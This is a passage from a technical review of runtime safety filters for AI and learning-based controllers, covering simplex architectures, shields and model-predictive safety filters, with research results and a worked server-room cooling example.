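Mehmood and colleagues first simulated robots that start on a circle and swap sides. Both controllers plan by optimising a predicted path, and the researchers deliberately made them unreliable by cutting the optimisation short. The backup only has to move the robots out of the circle on courses that never cross. In a run with seven robots, the backup failed at the eleventh step and proposed crossing courses. The decision module rejected them, and the stored sequence brought all seven robots out safely. In a run with 12 robots,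 the module overruled the AI controller ten times. All the robots reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units, just above the minimum allowed distance of 1.7.

For the seven robots, a reachability check that allowed for sensor errors took about 1.5 milliseconds on a laptop, and one with disturbances at every step took about 2 milliseconds. The robots act every 300 milliseconds, so either check used less than one per cent of the control interval. However, their motion is linear, so their reachable sets need much less computation.

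The second study used a detailed nonlinear model of the F-16 fighter that describes each aircraft with 16 variables. The aircraft start evenly spaced on a circle and fly towards its centre at 807 feet per second. The main controller steers each aircraft towards the opposite side, so without intervention they would all collide. The backup uses the neural networks from the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system, which Bak and Tran later showed to be unsafe even with two aircraft. A sequence passes if all aircraft stay at least 1,500 feet apart, remain within the model's flying limits, and end up nearly level and moving away from each other.

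With three aircraft, the networks alone allowed two of them to come within 175 feet of each other, while Black-Box Simplex kept them at least 1,602 feet apart. With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart. Black-Box Simplex let them come as close as 1,600 feet and so diverted them much less. With 15 aircraft, the networks alone led to a collision, whereas under Black-Box Simplex the aircraft flew in a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed and stayed at least 1,500.5 feet apart.

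These simulations had no disturbances, and a margin of half a foot above the limit would mean little in real air. The limit is generous, though, at three times the 500 feet that define a near mid-air collision. Computing time is a bigger concern. The laptop simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time, so simulating 15 aircraft one after another would be less than four times faster than real time. The controllers choose an action every two seconds, and in that time the laptop could simulate only about the next seven seconds of flight for all 15. Without faster code or several processors, a real system would often fall back on its stored sequence.

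### Switching back to the AI controller

In the original design, the unproven controller stays off after its first unrecoverable action until a person turns it on again. Black-Box Simplex returns control to the unproven controller as soon as one of its proposed actions passes the check. Hobbs and colleagues warn that rapid switching can wear out equipment, which in a cooling plant would mean valves and fans.

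Phan and colleagues propose two rules for returning control to the AI controller. One simulates the AI controller for several steps and returns control only if those steps would not trigger another switch to the backup. The other waits until the plant is a set distance from the switching boundary. In the server room, the backup might stay in charge until the room is half a degree cooler than the safety test requires. The choice of rule affects only performance, because the decision module still checks every action.

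Phan and colleagues' *Neural Simplex* also retrains the AI controller while the backup is in charge. The AI controller keeps proposing actions, which are not carried out. A simulator predicts the result of each, and training penalises the unrecoverable ones. These penalties proved essential in a test on balancing a pendulum. Some controllers were trained behind a filter that replaced each bad action with a safe one, and they learned only from the safe one. Once the filter was removed, these controllers produced an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs. Controllers penalised for their own bad actions produced none.

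The rover's AI controller triggered a switch to the backup in 456 of 10,000 runs, which gave it about 71,000 rounds of retraining. Phan and colleagues tested it without the backup from 1,000 starting points. Retraining cut the number of runs with an unrecoverable action from 100 to 8 and raised the number in which the rover reached its target from 865 to 970. They also simulated an artificial pancreas, where the backup can only stop the insulin pump because nothing can remove insulin already given. A deliberately undertrained controller failed in all 1,000 tests before retraining and in none afterward. Eight failures in 1,000 would still be far too many for most plants, so the backup is still needed after retraining, though less often.

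### Switching rules from barrier certificates

Computing a reachable set at every step can be too slow for fast plants. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) derives a switching rule that needs less computation from a barrier certificate for the backup controller. The certificate h has the opposite sign from the one in the previous section, so it is negative in unsafe states, and the backup can keep it from falling below zero.

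The decision module has to know whether h will still be positive after the AI controller's action. It estimates this with a Taylor expansion, which predicts a function's future value from its present value and its rates of change:

predicted h = h + h′ × t + h″ × t² / 2 + …

Here t is the control interval, and the rates of change depend on the proposed action. Engineers compute in advance the largest possible error in this estimate, and the module switches if the estimate minus this error is zero or less. Since the error bound applies only within the plant's normal operating range, the module also switches if the plant could leave that range before the next action. During operation, the test only requires evaluating a polynomial.

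Damare and colleagues tried this on a simulated microgrid, a small local power network, in which a neural network controls the voltage from solar panels. The voltage must stay within 3 per cent of its target, and each control step lasts 3.2 milliseconds. To find out whether the rule intervenes too early, they used a controller that kept raising the voltage. The module switched after an average of 127.4 steps, less than three steps before the voltage would have crossed the limit, at 130.2.

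They also searched 100,000 starting states per network layout for small input changes that would make the neural network fail. They found 8, 6 and 5 such cases in the three layouts. All of them led to unsafe voltages when the neural network acted alone, and none did with the switching rule. In 100 ordinary runs, the rule never triggered, and the neural network brought the voltage to its target in 67.5 milliseconds on average, compared with 102.3 for the backup. This is how the design is meant to work, with the AI controller providing the performance and the backup acting only in rare cases.

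### Two implementations for deep learning

A backup is of little use if the AI software can crash or corrupt the computer the backup runs on. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, run both on one chip but separate them with a hypervisor, a program that divides a computer into isolated virtual machines. The neural network runs on ordinary Linux with internet access, while the backup, the decision module and the connections to the motors are on the protected side.

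Nesti and colleagues built two physical systems. The first is a pendulum balanced on a rotating arm, with a switching rule based on an ellipse like the one above but in four dimensions. The backup takes over when V reaches 1 and returns control when V falls below 0.1. Computing V took less than half a microsecond, and the whole loop, including the neural network, always finished within its 4-millisecond limit. When somebody pushed the pendulum hard, the backup caught it. The rule has a gap because it checks the present state instead of the state the next action would cause. They acknowledge that a guarantee requires predicting that next state, but they left the prediction out to save time because they never saw the gap cause a failure in their experiments.

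The second system is a rover driving down a corridor. Its protected side caps the speed at 1.5 and then 1 metre per second as obstacles get closer, and stops the rover if they get too close. When the experimenters threw a cardboard box in the rover's path, the protected side triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. When they simulated an attack that doubled the neural network's speed commands, the caps took effect and the rover finished the course. They chose the distances that trigger the caps and the stop by experiment, so these results demonstrate the isolation but do not prove that the rover can always stop.

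Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, tested a delivery robot that must stay within 1 metre of its path. They ran 1.19 million simulations of the backup controller from different starting positions instead of proving it safe. When the robot started in the backup's safe region, it strayed at most 0.681 metres from the path and took up to 12.45 seconds to settle. They made the backup stay in control for at least that long, because switching too quickly between two controllers can make a system unstable even if each controller would keep it stable on its own. The results below are for a simulated track with sharp corners.

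| Controller | Largest distance from path | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Undertrained AI controller alone | 2.753 m | 0.805 m/s |
| Undertrained AI controller with backup | 0.936 m | 0.500 m/s |
| Fully trained AI controller alone | 1.375 m | 0.730 m/s |
| Fully trained AI controller with backup | 0.708 m | 0.492 m/s |
| Backup alone | 0.539 m | 0.490 m/s |

Both combinations met the 1-metre requirement but exceeded the predicted 0.681 metres. Jäger and colleagues attribute the larger excess to sharp corners, which their many simulations of the backup had not covered. The combinations were hardly faster than the backup alone on this track. On a gently curving track, the fully trained controller drove at 0.54 metres per second both with and without the backup.

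### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The best-known system of this kind in regular service is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which protects fighter aircraft from human pilots' mistakes. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if a recovery began now and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. On the F-16, the recovery is always to roll until the wings are level, then pull up at five times the force of gravity. If the predicted path plus a safety margin touches the terrain, the system takes over, and it returns control to the pilot as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground.

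In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues recount that the instructor was shouting over the radio for the student to recover when Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The manufacturer's count, in Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, is 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Flying an intact aircraft into the ground accounts for 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, and the laboratory estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of such crashes. The system has been on the F-35 since 2019, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that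 the Navy's Super Hornets and Growlers will get it next.

Pilots can turn Auto GCAS off, so it helps only if they leave it on. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots stop using it. The designers therefore ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering. In a 1995 study of what counts as interference, pilots dived at the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded from the results that an intervention is not a nuisance if it comes less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment when recovery is still possible. Pilots can also interrupt a recovery or choose smaller safety margins for low flying, and the system stays inactive during landing and refuelling.

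Auto GCAS also stays inactive if a subsystem it depends on has failed, because a wrong reading could make it fly a healthy aircraft into the ground. This is sensible with a pilot on board, but in a server room run by an AI controller, the same rule would leave the controller unchecked whenever the thermometer failed. A safer default there would be to raise the cooling to 120 kW.

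## Predictive shields: simulating a proposed action and blocking unsafe ones

When a simplex architecture rejects an action, the backup controller chooses what to do instead, even if several other actions would have been safe. A *shield* is a safety filter that uses a model of the plant to determine which actions are safe in the current state. It blocks the unsafe ones and lets the AI controller choose among the rest.

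### Solving a game in advance

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues compute the whole shield before learning begins. One example is a 100-litre hot-water tank. Each second, up to 1 litre flows out, and 1 to 2 litres flow in if the valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear.

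They write such rules in *linear temporal logic*, which adds terms like "always" and "at the next step" to ordinary logic. The shield is then computed as follows:

1. Translate the rule into an automaton, a simple machine that keeps track of whatever the rule depends on, such as how long the valve has been open.
2. Write a coarse, finite model of the plant that allows everything the real plant might do.
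3. Combine the two into a game. In each round the environment picks any observation that the model allows, and the controller picks an action. The controller loses if it ever breaks the rule.
4. Delete all losing states, then all states from which the environment can force the game into a deleted state, and repeat until nothing changes.
5. In each remaining state, permit only the actions that lead to another remaining state, whatever the environment does.

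The tank's game has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second. The shield prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres.

In the server room, the procedure first deletes the 30 states from which the next reading can exceed 27 °C even if the controller raises cooling. Four more rounds delete 20, 12, 6 and 2 states, leaving the 567 recoverable ones. If the controller had to hold cooling at its new level for three minutes after every reduction, a drop to 40 kW would be safe only up to 23.4 °C instead of 25.0 °C.

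Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield blocks an action only if some plant consistent with the model could break the rule afterwards. A coarser model therefore causes more false refusals. If the real plant does something the model excludes, the game counts as won and the shield permits every action from then on. This makes sense in the proof, which only covers plants that fit the model, but a cooling system should instead switch to full cooling and raise an alarm.

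### Computing only the next decision

The table of permitted actions grows exponentially with the number of quantities in the state. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) cites an earlier shield for a game with several moving opponents that took about six hours to compute, even with a horizon of only ten steps. The paper's alternative, *online shielding*, analyses only the states the plant could be in at the next decision.

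For example, if the server room is at 25.5 °C and cooling is set to 60 kW for the coming minute, the next reading will be between 24.9 and 26.1 °C. The shield has that minute to check the available actions for each of the 13 possible readings in that range, and can ignore the other states.

Könighofer and colleagues tested the method on a two-player version of the computer game Snake. A snake chooses a direction only at junctions, so the shield can analyse the next junction while the snake is in a corridor. For each choice, a program calculates the lowest achievable probability of a collision, given a statistical model of the other snake. The shield then blocks choices that are much riskier than the safest one. If engineers set the tolerance to a factor of two and the safest corridor has a 10 per cent risk, the shield allows a corridor with a 20 per cent risk. This rule always leaves at least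 one choice available, but it does not limit the risk itself.

With a horizon of up to 17 steps, each computation took less than a second on a laptop. With 20 steps the slowest took about three seconds, and with nearly 30 steps some took minutes. The length of the snakes hardly affected the computation time, although the number of game states grows exponentially with length. With a horizon of 15 steps, the shielded snake won about 96 per cent of games after training, compared with 54 per cent for the unshielded one.

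*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a later version of this work, also recalculates the risks whenever the other snake chooses a corridor. In their survey, Könighofer and colleagues recommend online shielding for settings where the system can safely wait if the computation runs late. A server room keeps warming during the wait, so its filter would have to raise the cooling whenever the computation runs late.

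### Simulating a recovery

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, Osbert Bastani replaces the table with a simulation at every step:

1. Simulate the AI controller's action for one step.
2. From the resulting state, simulate a recovery policy for up to a fixed number of steps.
3. Carry out the AI controller's action if the simulated plant reaches a set of states where a simple controller can hold it, without leaving its limits on the way. Otherwise, let the backup act.

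The backup here is a policy that responds to each new state, whereas Black-Box Simplex stores a fixed sequence of commands. This backup consists of the recovery policy, which can be a neural network, and the simple holding controller. As in Black-Box Simplex, the recovery policy does not have to be proved safe, and a poor policy or a slow simulation leads to false refusals rather than accidents.

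Engineers still have to prove that the simple controller can hold the plant. In the server room, the holding set is the invariant set with 120 kW of cooling. Bastani's test case is a pole on a moving cart, where the pole falls over without correction. An optimisation program finds a region around the upright position that the plant never leaves under a simple feedback controller, much like the ellipse in the previous section. The program uses a polynomial approximation of the cart's equations, so the proof does not strictly cover the original equations.

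The cart had to move right while the pole stayed within 0.15 radians (about 9 degrees) of upright. In runs of 200 steps, the length used in training, the AI controller without a shield was always safe and moved the cart farther than the shielded one. In runs of 1,000 steps, the unshielded controller still moved the cart well, but the pole was almost never within its limit. The shielded controller stayed safe throughout. A version with no recovery policy was also safe, but the cart hardly moved because it could never leave the holding set.

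### Random disturbances

One simulation is enough only if the model predicts a single future. Li and Bastani (2019), in *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics*, extend the method to plants with random disturbances whose distribution is known. They simulate the recovery many times and draw a box around all the simulated states at each time step. The boxes form a tube, and an action passes if the whole tube lies within the limits and its last box lies within the holding set.

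The guarantee involves two probabilities. For each box, a real recovery falls inside with probability at least 1 − ε, and the engineers can be confident of this with probability at least 1 − δ, since the simulations could have been unrepresentative. For a recovery with T steps, both error probabilities are multiplied by T + 1, the number of boxes. The required number of simulations N, for a plant with n quantities, is given by

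N ≥ (n × ln(2eN / n) + ln(4 / δ)) / ε²

Suppose a recovery in the server room takes five minutes, and temperature is the only uncertain quantity. To be 99 per cent confident that the recovery stays in the tube with 99 per cent probability, this formula requires about nine million simulations per check. Halving ε would roughly quadruple that number.

Li and Bastani used 1,500 simulations in their experiments. With four quantities and a δ of 1 per cent, the formula gives an ε of about 16 per cent per box, so it gives no guarantee for a tube of seven or more boxes. To save time, they also computed the boxes once, from a single starting state, and reused them. They acknowledge that this breaks the guarantee, but expect the method to be much safer in practice than the formula implies.

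They tested it on the cart and on two simulated vehicles among obstacles, with 50 scenarios and three random seeds for each task. The robust shield had no safety failures, though with 150 runs per task the true failure rate could still be as high as 2 per cent. The AI controller alone often failed, and the shield without the tube was only slightly safer. On the hardest task, the robust shield reduced the chance of reaching the goal by about 20 per cent.

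Even the full guarantee covers only one recovery at a time. Li and Bastani point out that no method can guarantee safety forever if every step carries some chance of a very large disturbance. A server room's controller makes 1,440 decisions a day, so a 1 per cent risk per recovery could matter if recoveries were frequent.

### Choosing among the safe actions

Suppose again that the room is at 25.5 °C with 60 kW of cooling, and the shield blocks a drop to 40 kW. Holding at 60 kW and raising to 80 kW would both keep the room safe. A fixed fallback always raises cooling, a random choice between the two raises it half the time, and a shield that looks for the best safe action would probably hold at 60 kW to save electricity.

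Alshiekh and colleagues let the controller submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield takes the first safe one. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, instead simulate where each safe action would lead. A Dyna-Q agent learns a table of how valuable each action is in each state, and a model of its environment, which it uses for extra practice. The shield checks whether the agent's preferred course is safe for the next few steps. If it isn't, the shield copies the nearby part of the table and practises in the model, replacing every unsafe move with a safe one. It then usually picks the action with the highest updated value, but sometimes picks a random one to escape loops. A separate safety controller, which Jin and colleagues assume is available, checks the final choice.

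They trained agents in grids of 36 or 49 cells and then changed the grids without retraining. In one test, new obstacles blocked the learned route. In the other, a gate on the route stayed closed until the third time step. The table shows the average number of steps compared with the shortest safe route. A horizon of 0 covers only the next move, and each increase of 1 adds another move.

| Agent | New obstacles | Closed gate |
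|---|---|---|
| No shield | Collided | Collided |
| Shield that stops the agent | Never arrived | 1.000 |
| Predictive shield, horizon 0 | Never arrived | 1.073 |
| Predictive shield, horizon 1 | 1.062 | 1.058 |
| Predictive shield, horizon 2 | 1.046 | 1.050 |
| No shield, retrained in the changed grid | 1.000 | 1.354 |

Looking one move further ahead was enough to get around the obstacles. The agent that stopped did best at the gate, but only because the gate soon opened. Jin and colleagues note that if the gate had stayed closed until the seventh step or later, a detour would have been better. The retrained agent always took the detour, while the predictive shield changed course when the gate opened.

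A short horizon is acceptable here because it affects only the choice among safe actions, and the separate safety controller prevents collisions at any horizon. In the server room, by contrast, a safety check with a horizon of only two minutes missed the overheating. The safety controller also needs information about the new obstacles, so these results do not show that the method can handle undetected changes.

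Computing time is another limitation. With new obstacles, the shield took 1.15 seconds per step at horizon 1 and 1.76 seconds at horizon 2, even in these tiny grids. Moving obstacles would be harder, because Jin and colleagues calculate that by the third predicted step, a single obstacle that moves one cell at a time could be in any of 25 cells, more than half the grid.

### Shielding a controller that is still learning

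Alshiekh and colleagues consider two ways to assign reward when a shield replaces an action during training. The learning program can punish the blocked action, so that the controller learns to avoid it, or give the blocked action the reward that the replacement earned. With the second option, the controller may learn to propose unsafe actions because the shield always replaces them with good ones. Alshiekh and colleagues keep the shield on after training in both cases, since punishment does not guarantee that the controller has unlearned every unsafe action. Controllers can come to depend heavily on such protection, as the pendulum controllers in the previous section did when they failed in every run after their filter was removed.

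Punishment can also make a controller too cautious. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' grid tests, the only agent to find the shortest path submitted three ranked actions and received no punishment for blocked ones. Shielding did not slow learning in any of their tests and often sped it up. A simulated car learned faster with a shield and never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. Existing proofs that a learning method eventually finds the best policy still apply with a shield, because the plant and the shield together behave like a new plant. For the proofs to apply, the shield must choose replacement actions by a fixed rule, and the learner must see the shield's internal state if the safety rule depends on past events.

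A very strict shield can prevent a controller from discovering better behaviour. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) therefore describes a shield that allows small short-term risks. In Pac-Man and a simulated warehouse, this led to fewer safety violations and better performance than learning without a shield. For a real plant, engineers would have to decide whether such risks are acceptable, or let the controller explore only in a simulator.

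### Shields learned from data

All the shields described so far need a model of the plant or of the dangers around it. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) train neural networks to predict whether a simulated four-legged robot will fall within a given time. If the predicted safety is too low, the shield adjusts the action slightly. Training also penalises the controller for the size of each correction, so that it learns to need fewer.

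The robot fell less often with the shield than with two alternative methods when its actions were noisy or something pushed it. Looking 25 steps ahead (half a second) worked better than looking 50 steps ahead, because the longer predictions were harder to learn and made the shield too cautious in unfamiliar conditions. The method has no formal guarantee, and its networks must learn from examples of falls. For a server room, engineers would have to produce examples of overheating in a simulator.

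Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, do certify a probability. They look for a set of states in which the controller can keep the plant for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. Their program works backwards from the last step, using recorded data to estimate the chance of staying in the set, and subtracts a safety margin that is larger where there are fewer data. If the AI controller proposes an action that isn't permitted, the shield can substitute the permitted action that the controller scores highest.

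A set chosen because it looks safe in one batch of data may look safe partly by chance. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore use one batch to find a larger set and a second, independent batch to test it. The shield uses the new set only if it passes, and the certificate then holds at a chosen confidence level. The method needs a small safe set to start from. It also assumes that the transition probabilities are weighted sums of known features, with weights that the program can learn.

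The certified probability covers only N steps, and the main algorithm uses N = 1. If ε is 1 per cent and the controller acts once a minute, the guaranteed probability of staying in the set for an hour is 0.99^60, or about 55 per cent. When the plant leaves the set, the algorithm ends the run or resets the system. An overheating server room cannot be reset, so it would need a backup controller that works outside the certified set.

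## Model-predictive safety filters: correcting an action as little as possible

A shield chooses from a list of actions, such as the seven cooling levels in the server room. Many plants accept any value within a range, so an optimisation program can search for the safe action closest to the AI controller's proposal. The technique comes from *model predictive control*, in which a computer uses a model of the plant to look for the sequence of actions that performs best, carries out only the first, and plans again at the next control interval. A *predictive safety filter* instead looks for a safe sequence whose first action differs as little as possible from the proposal.

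### The optimisation problem

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, gave the filter the following form. At every control interval, it solves

minimise ‖u − v(0)‖ over all plans v(0), v(1), …, v(N − 1)

subject to these conditions:

- x(0) is the present state
- x(i + 1) = f(x(i), v(i)) for every step i from 0 to N − 1
- x(i) lies in X(i) and v(i) lies in U(i) for the same steps
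- x(N) lies in S

Here u is the AI controller's proposal, v(0) is the action that the filter applies, and the double bars denote the distance between them. N is the horizon in steps. The function f is the model of the plant, and x(i) is the state it predicts after i steps. X(i) and U(i) are the sets of states and actions that the filter permits at step i. They match the real limits at step 0 and tighten at later steps to allow for errors in the model. S is the *terminal set*, usually an invariant set in which a known *terminal controller* can hold the plant.

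If the proposal is safe, the solver can choose v(0) = u, so the distance is zero and the proposal goes through unchanged. The later actions don't count towards the distance, because the solver plans them only to check that a safe continuation exists. When an AI controller sets several things at once, such as water temperature and fan speed, engineers must decide how to weigh a change in one against a change in another.

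### The server room with a corrected action

Suppose again that the room is at 25.5 °C with 60 kW of cooling, and the AI controller proposes 40 kW. Cooling can now take any value from 0 to 120 kW, but can still change by at most 20 kW a minute. The terminal set is the invariant set with 120 kW of cooling, and the horizon is five minutes.

If the filter applies c kW, with c between 40 and 60, and cooling then rises as fast as it can, heat exceeds cooling for up to four minutes. The total warming is at most

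0.01 × ((120 − c) + (100 − c) + (80 − c) + (60 − c)) = 0.01 × (360 − 4c)

The room can warm by only 1.5 °C, so 360 − 4c must not exceed 150, and c must be at least 52.5. The filter therefore changes the proposed 40 kW to 52.5 kW. Its plan continues with 72.5, 92.5, 112.5 and 120 kW, and the room peaks at exactly 27 °C. Switching to the backup controller would impose 80 kW, and a shield limited to the seven levels could get no closer to the proposal than 60 kW.

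The result depends on the horizon, because the plan must reach 120 kW of cooling before it ends. With a four-minute horizon, the smallest permitted value is 60 kW. With three minutes it is 80 kW, and with two there is no solution. A larger terminal set can make up for a short horizon. If engineers had already computed all the recoverable states and used them as the terminal set, a one-minute plan would also give 52.5 kW.

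### Why a next plan always exists

A filter that finds a plan now but none a minute later would be of little use. The property that rules this out is *recursive feasibility*, meaning that a solution at one step guarantees a solution at the next. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, outline the standard proof for a model without errors:

1. Suppose the solver has found a plan of N actions. All its predicted states are within the limits, and the last one is in the terminal set.
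2. The filter carries out the first action. Because the model is exact, the plant arrives at the predicted state x(1).
3. The remaining N − 1 actions would take the plant from there through the same predicted states to x(N), in the terminal set.
4. Add the terminal controller's action at x(N). It keeps the plant in the terminal set because that set is invariant.
5. The result is a plan of N actions that meets every condition, so the next problem has a solution, and the same argument applies at every later step.

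The solver doesn't have to use this plan and may find one closer to the next proposal. As with Black-Box Simplex, the AI controller can propose anything, but a safe plan must exist at the first step. In the server room, the plan sure to work a minute later is 72.5, 92.5, 112.5, 120 and 120 kW.

### Tightening the limits

Step 2 of the proof fails if the plant doesn't reach the predicted state. *Constraint tightening* allows for this by planning with stricter limits than the real ones. Suppose the server room's model assumes 90 kW of heat, but the servers may give off up to 120 kW. The room may then warm by up to 0.3 °C more than predicted each minute, so the filter lowers the temperature limit by 0.3 °C for every minute it predicts ahead.

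| Minute | Planned cooling | Predicted reading | Tightened limit | Hottest possible reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5 kW | 25.875 °C | 26.7 °C | 26.175 °C |
| 2 | 72.5 kW | 26.050 °C | 26.4 °C | 26.650 °C |
| 3 | 92.5 kW | 26.025 °C | 26.1 °C | 26.925 °C |
| 4 | 112.5 kW | 25.800 °C | 25.8 °C | 27.000 °C |
| 5 | 120 kW | 25.500 °C | 25.5 °C | 27.000 °C |

After the first minute, the room may be 0.3 °C warmer than planned, which raises every later prediction by the same amount. But each of those predictions is now one minute nearer, so its limit is 0.3 °C higher, and the rest of the old plan still stays within the limits. Tightening the limits in this way gives the same 52.5 kW as the worst-case calculation.

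In the server room, the margin grows steadily because an unexpectedly warm room stays warm. In many plants, feedback can pull the state back towards the plan, and errors fade. Wabersich and Zeilinger therefore shrink the limits at step i by the fraction

ε × (1 + √ρ + (√ρ)² + … + (√ρ)^(i − 1))

where ε sets the size of the first reduction, and ρ, a number between 0 and 1, describes how slowly feedback removes a deviation. In their test on a simulated pendulum, ε was 0.02, ρ was 0.99 and the horizon was 20 steps, which makes the terminal set about 38 per cent narrower.

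They prove that for every choice of ε, the filter tolerates model error up to some positive bound. If the error stays below that bound at all times with a given probability, and the first problem has a solution, the plant stays safe forever with at least that probability. The amount of tightening a plant needs depends on how accurate its twin is.

### When the solver finds nothing

The 2018 filter assumes less about the terminal set. Once the plant reaches the set, the terminal controller must keep the plant within its limits from then on, but may let it leave the set. Step 4 of the proof then no longer holds, and the solver may not find a full-length plan.

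In that case, the filter solves the problem again with a horizon of N − 1 steps. If the model is exact, the rest of the old plan is sure to satisfy this shorter problem. If the next full-length problem also fails, the filter tries N − 2 steps, and so on. When the horizon reaches zero, the plant is in the terminal set, and the terminal controller takes over until the solver finds a full-length plan.

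Black-Box Simplex, by contrast, carries out the next stored command. Solving a shorter problem takes more computation, but it starts from the latest measurement and can correct for deviations from the old plan. If the solver runs out of time, a stored action is the only one available.

### From a simulated pendulum to a racing car

In the pendulum test, a learning program had to swing a pendulum from hanging to upright without overshooting by more than 5 degrees. The filter learned its model from data, which at first covered only positions near the bottom. The optimisation problem therefore also requires the model's uncertainty to stay small along the whole plan, to keep plans out of unfamiliar regions. The program succeeded after eight attempts, or about 30 seconds of practice, without breaking a limit, whereas it did break the limits when run without the filter. The filter intervened less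 as the model improved.

Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues (2021), in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control*, then tried the method on a physical 1:28 scale radio-controlled car, on a track 80 centimetres wide. As far as they knew, nobody had tested such a filter on a physical system with such fast and complex motion. The filter's model of the car included the sideways forces on the tyres, which matter when cornering at speed. A laptop planned 60 steps ahead and sent 80 commands a second, so each plan covered 0.75 seconds and had to be ready within 12.5 milliseconds. Tearle and colleagues give no measured solver times.

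In one experiment, a person steered a car with a joystick. The filter left the commands almost unchanged while the person drove normally. When the person deliberately failed to turn at corners or swerved towards the wall, the filter changed both steering and throttle and kept the car on the track.

In the other experiment, a neural network learned to imitate an expert controller while driving the car. At first the network tried to cut corners, and the filter intervened several times over a few laps. After a few rounds of training, the network drove more consistently and needed almost no large corrections. The experiment demonstrates the method but doesn't measure how often the filter intervenes, because Tearle and colleagues show the interventions only as colours on a map of the track.

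### Models made of neural networks

The racing filter relied on equations that engineers had written for the car. For plants without good equations, researchers often train an *ensemble* of several neural networks, each of which predicts the next state and the size of its random variation. If the networks disagree, they probably had too little training data for that situation. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter called UPSi that uses this disagreement.

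UPSi separates randomness in the plant from uncertainty in the model. For each quantity in the state, it divides the variance due to randomness by the total variance, which also includes the variance between the networks' predictions. If randomness contributes 9 units and differences between the networks contribute 1, the ratio is 0.9. A plan may use only states and actions for which the average of these ratios exceeds a threshold, set at 0.7 or 0.9 in the experiments. Without this condition, the solver could find a plan that looks safe only because the model's predictions for it are wrong.

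UPSi computes an ellipsoidal region around each predicted state in the plan. Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that these regions contain every state the plant could reach, provided the networks are accurate wherever they agree and don't underestimate the randomness. In a test with a pole on a cart, the regions contained all 100,000 simulated runs. UPSi begins with a small terminal set around the starting states, where a known controller works, and adds states from which it has found safe plans.

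The simpler version used for training approximates the regions, applies the certainty test only to the centre of each one, and has no feedback controller to keep the regions small. These shortcuts remove the formal guarantee. The fallback also has a gap, because if the solver keeps failing until the stored plan runs out, the filter applies the learning program's action unchanged. The table compares this version with XMPSC, an earlier filter for the same kind of model that has no certainty condition.

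| Simulated task | Quantities in the state | Steps without a solution, UPSi | The same, XMPSC | Average solving time, UPSi | The same, XMPSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 0.04% | 0.56% | 0.04–0.10 s | 0.25–0.96 s |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 0.75% | 7.15% | 0.27–1.7 s | 0.41–9.1 s |
| Drone | 12 | 0.42% | 0.65% | 10–26 s | 4.7–37 s |

The ranges cover eight training runs with different random seeds. UPSi also led to fewer safety violations in all three tasks, especially with the cart and the drone. The controllers trained with it performed about as well as those trained without a filter. In evaluation, UPSi changed at least 81 per cent of the drone's actions, although many of the changes may have been small. The solving times are too long for real-time use on the drone. They would be less of a problem in a building where the controller acts once a minute, but a data centre has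 far more than 12 quantities.

### Making the plant settle

A plant can stay within its limits and still swing up and down forever. *MPC as a Copilot* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a filter called PS2F that also makes the plant settle at a chosen operating point. An ordinary model predictive controller first computes its best plan for reaching that point. The plan's total cost, V, adds up the distance from the point and the control effort at every step.

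PS2F then searches for the action closest to the AI controller's proposal, with two extra conditions on the plan that starts with that action. After M steps, this new plan must reach the same state as the best plan, so that it can follow the best plan from there. Over those M steps, its cost may exceed the best plan's by at most a × ℓ, where ℓ is the cost of the new plan's first step and a is a number that engineers choose.

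The cost of the whole plan is therefore at most V + a × ℓ. The first step accounts for ℓ of this, so the remaining steps have a cost of at most V − (1 − a) × ℓ. If a is less than 1, the cost of the best plan falls at every step, and the plant approaches the operating point whatever the AI controller proposes. If a is 1 or more, only the safety guarantee remains. Engineers can use a large value of a while the AI controller explores and a smaller one when the plant should settle.

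Yan and colleagues tested PS2F on a simulated system with two quantities, using a = 0.95 and M = 2. One command exceeded its limit by up to 20 per cent, and the other would have made a quantity grow by 10 per cent every step. PS2F still brought both quantities towards zero. As they approached it, the range of permitted actions shrank to a single point, so the AI controller gradually lost all influence.

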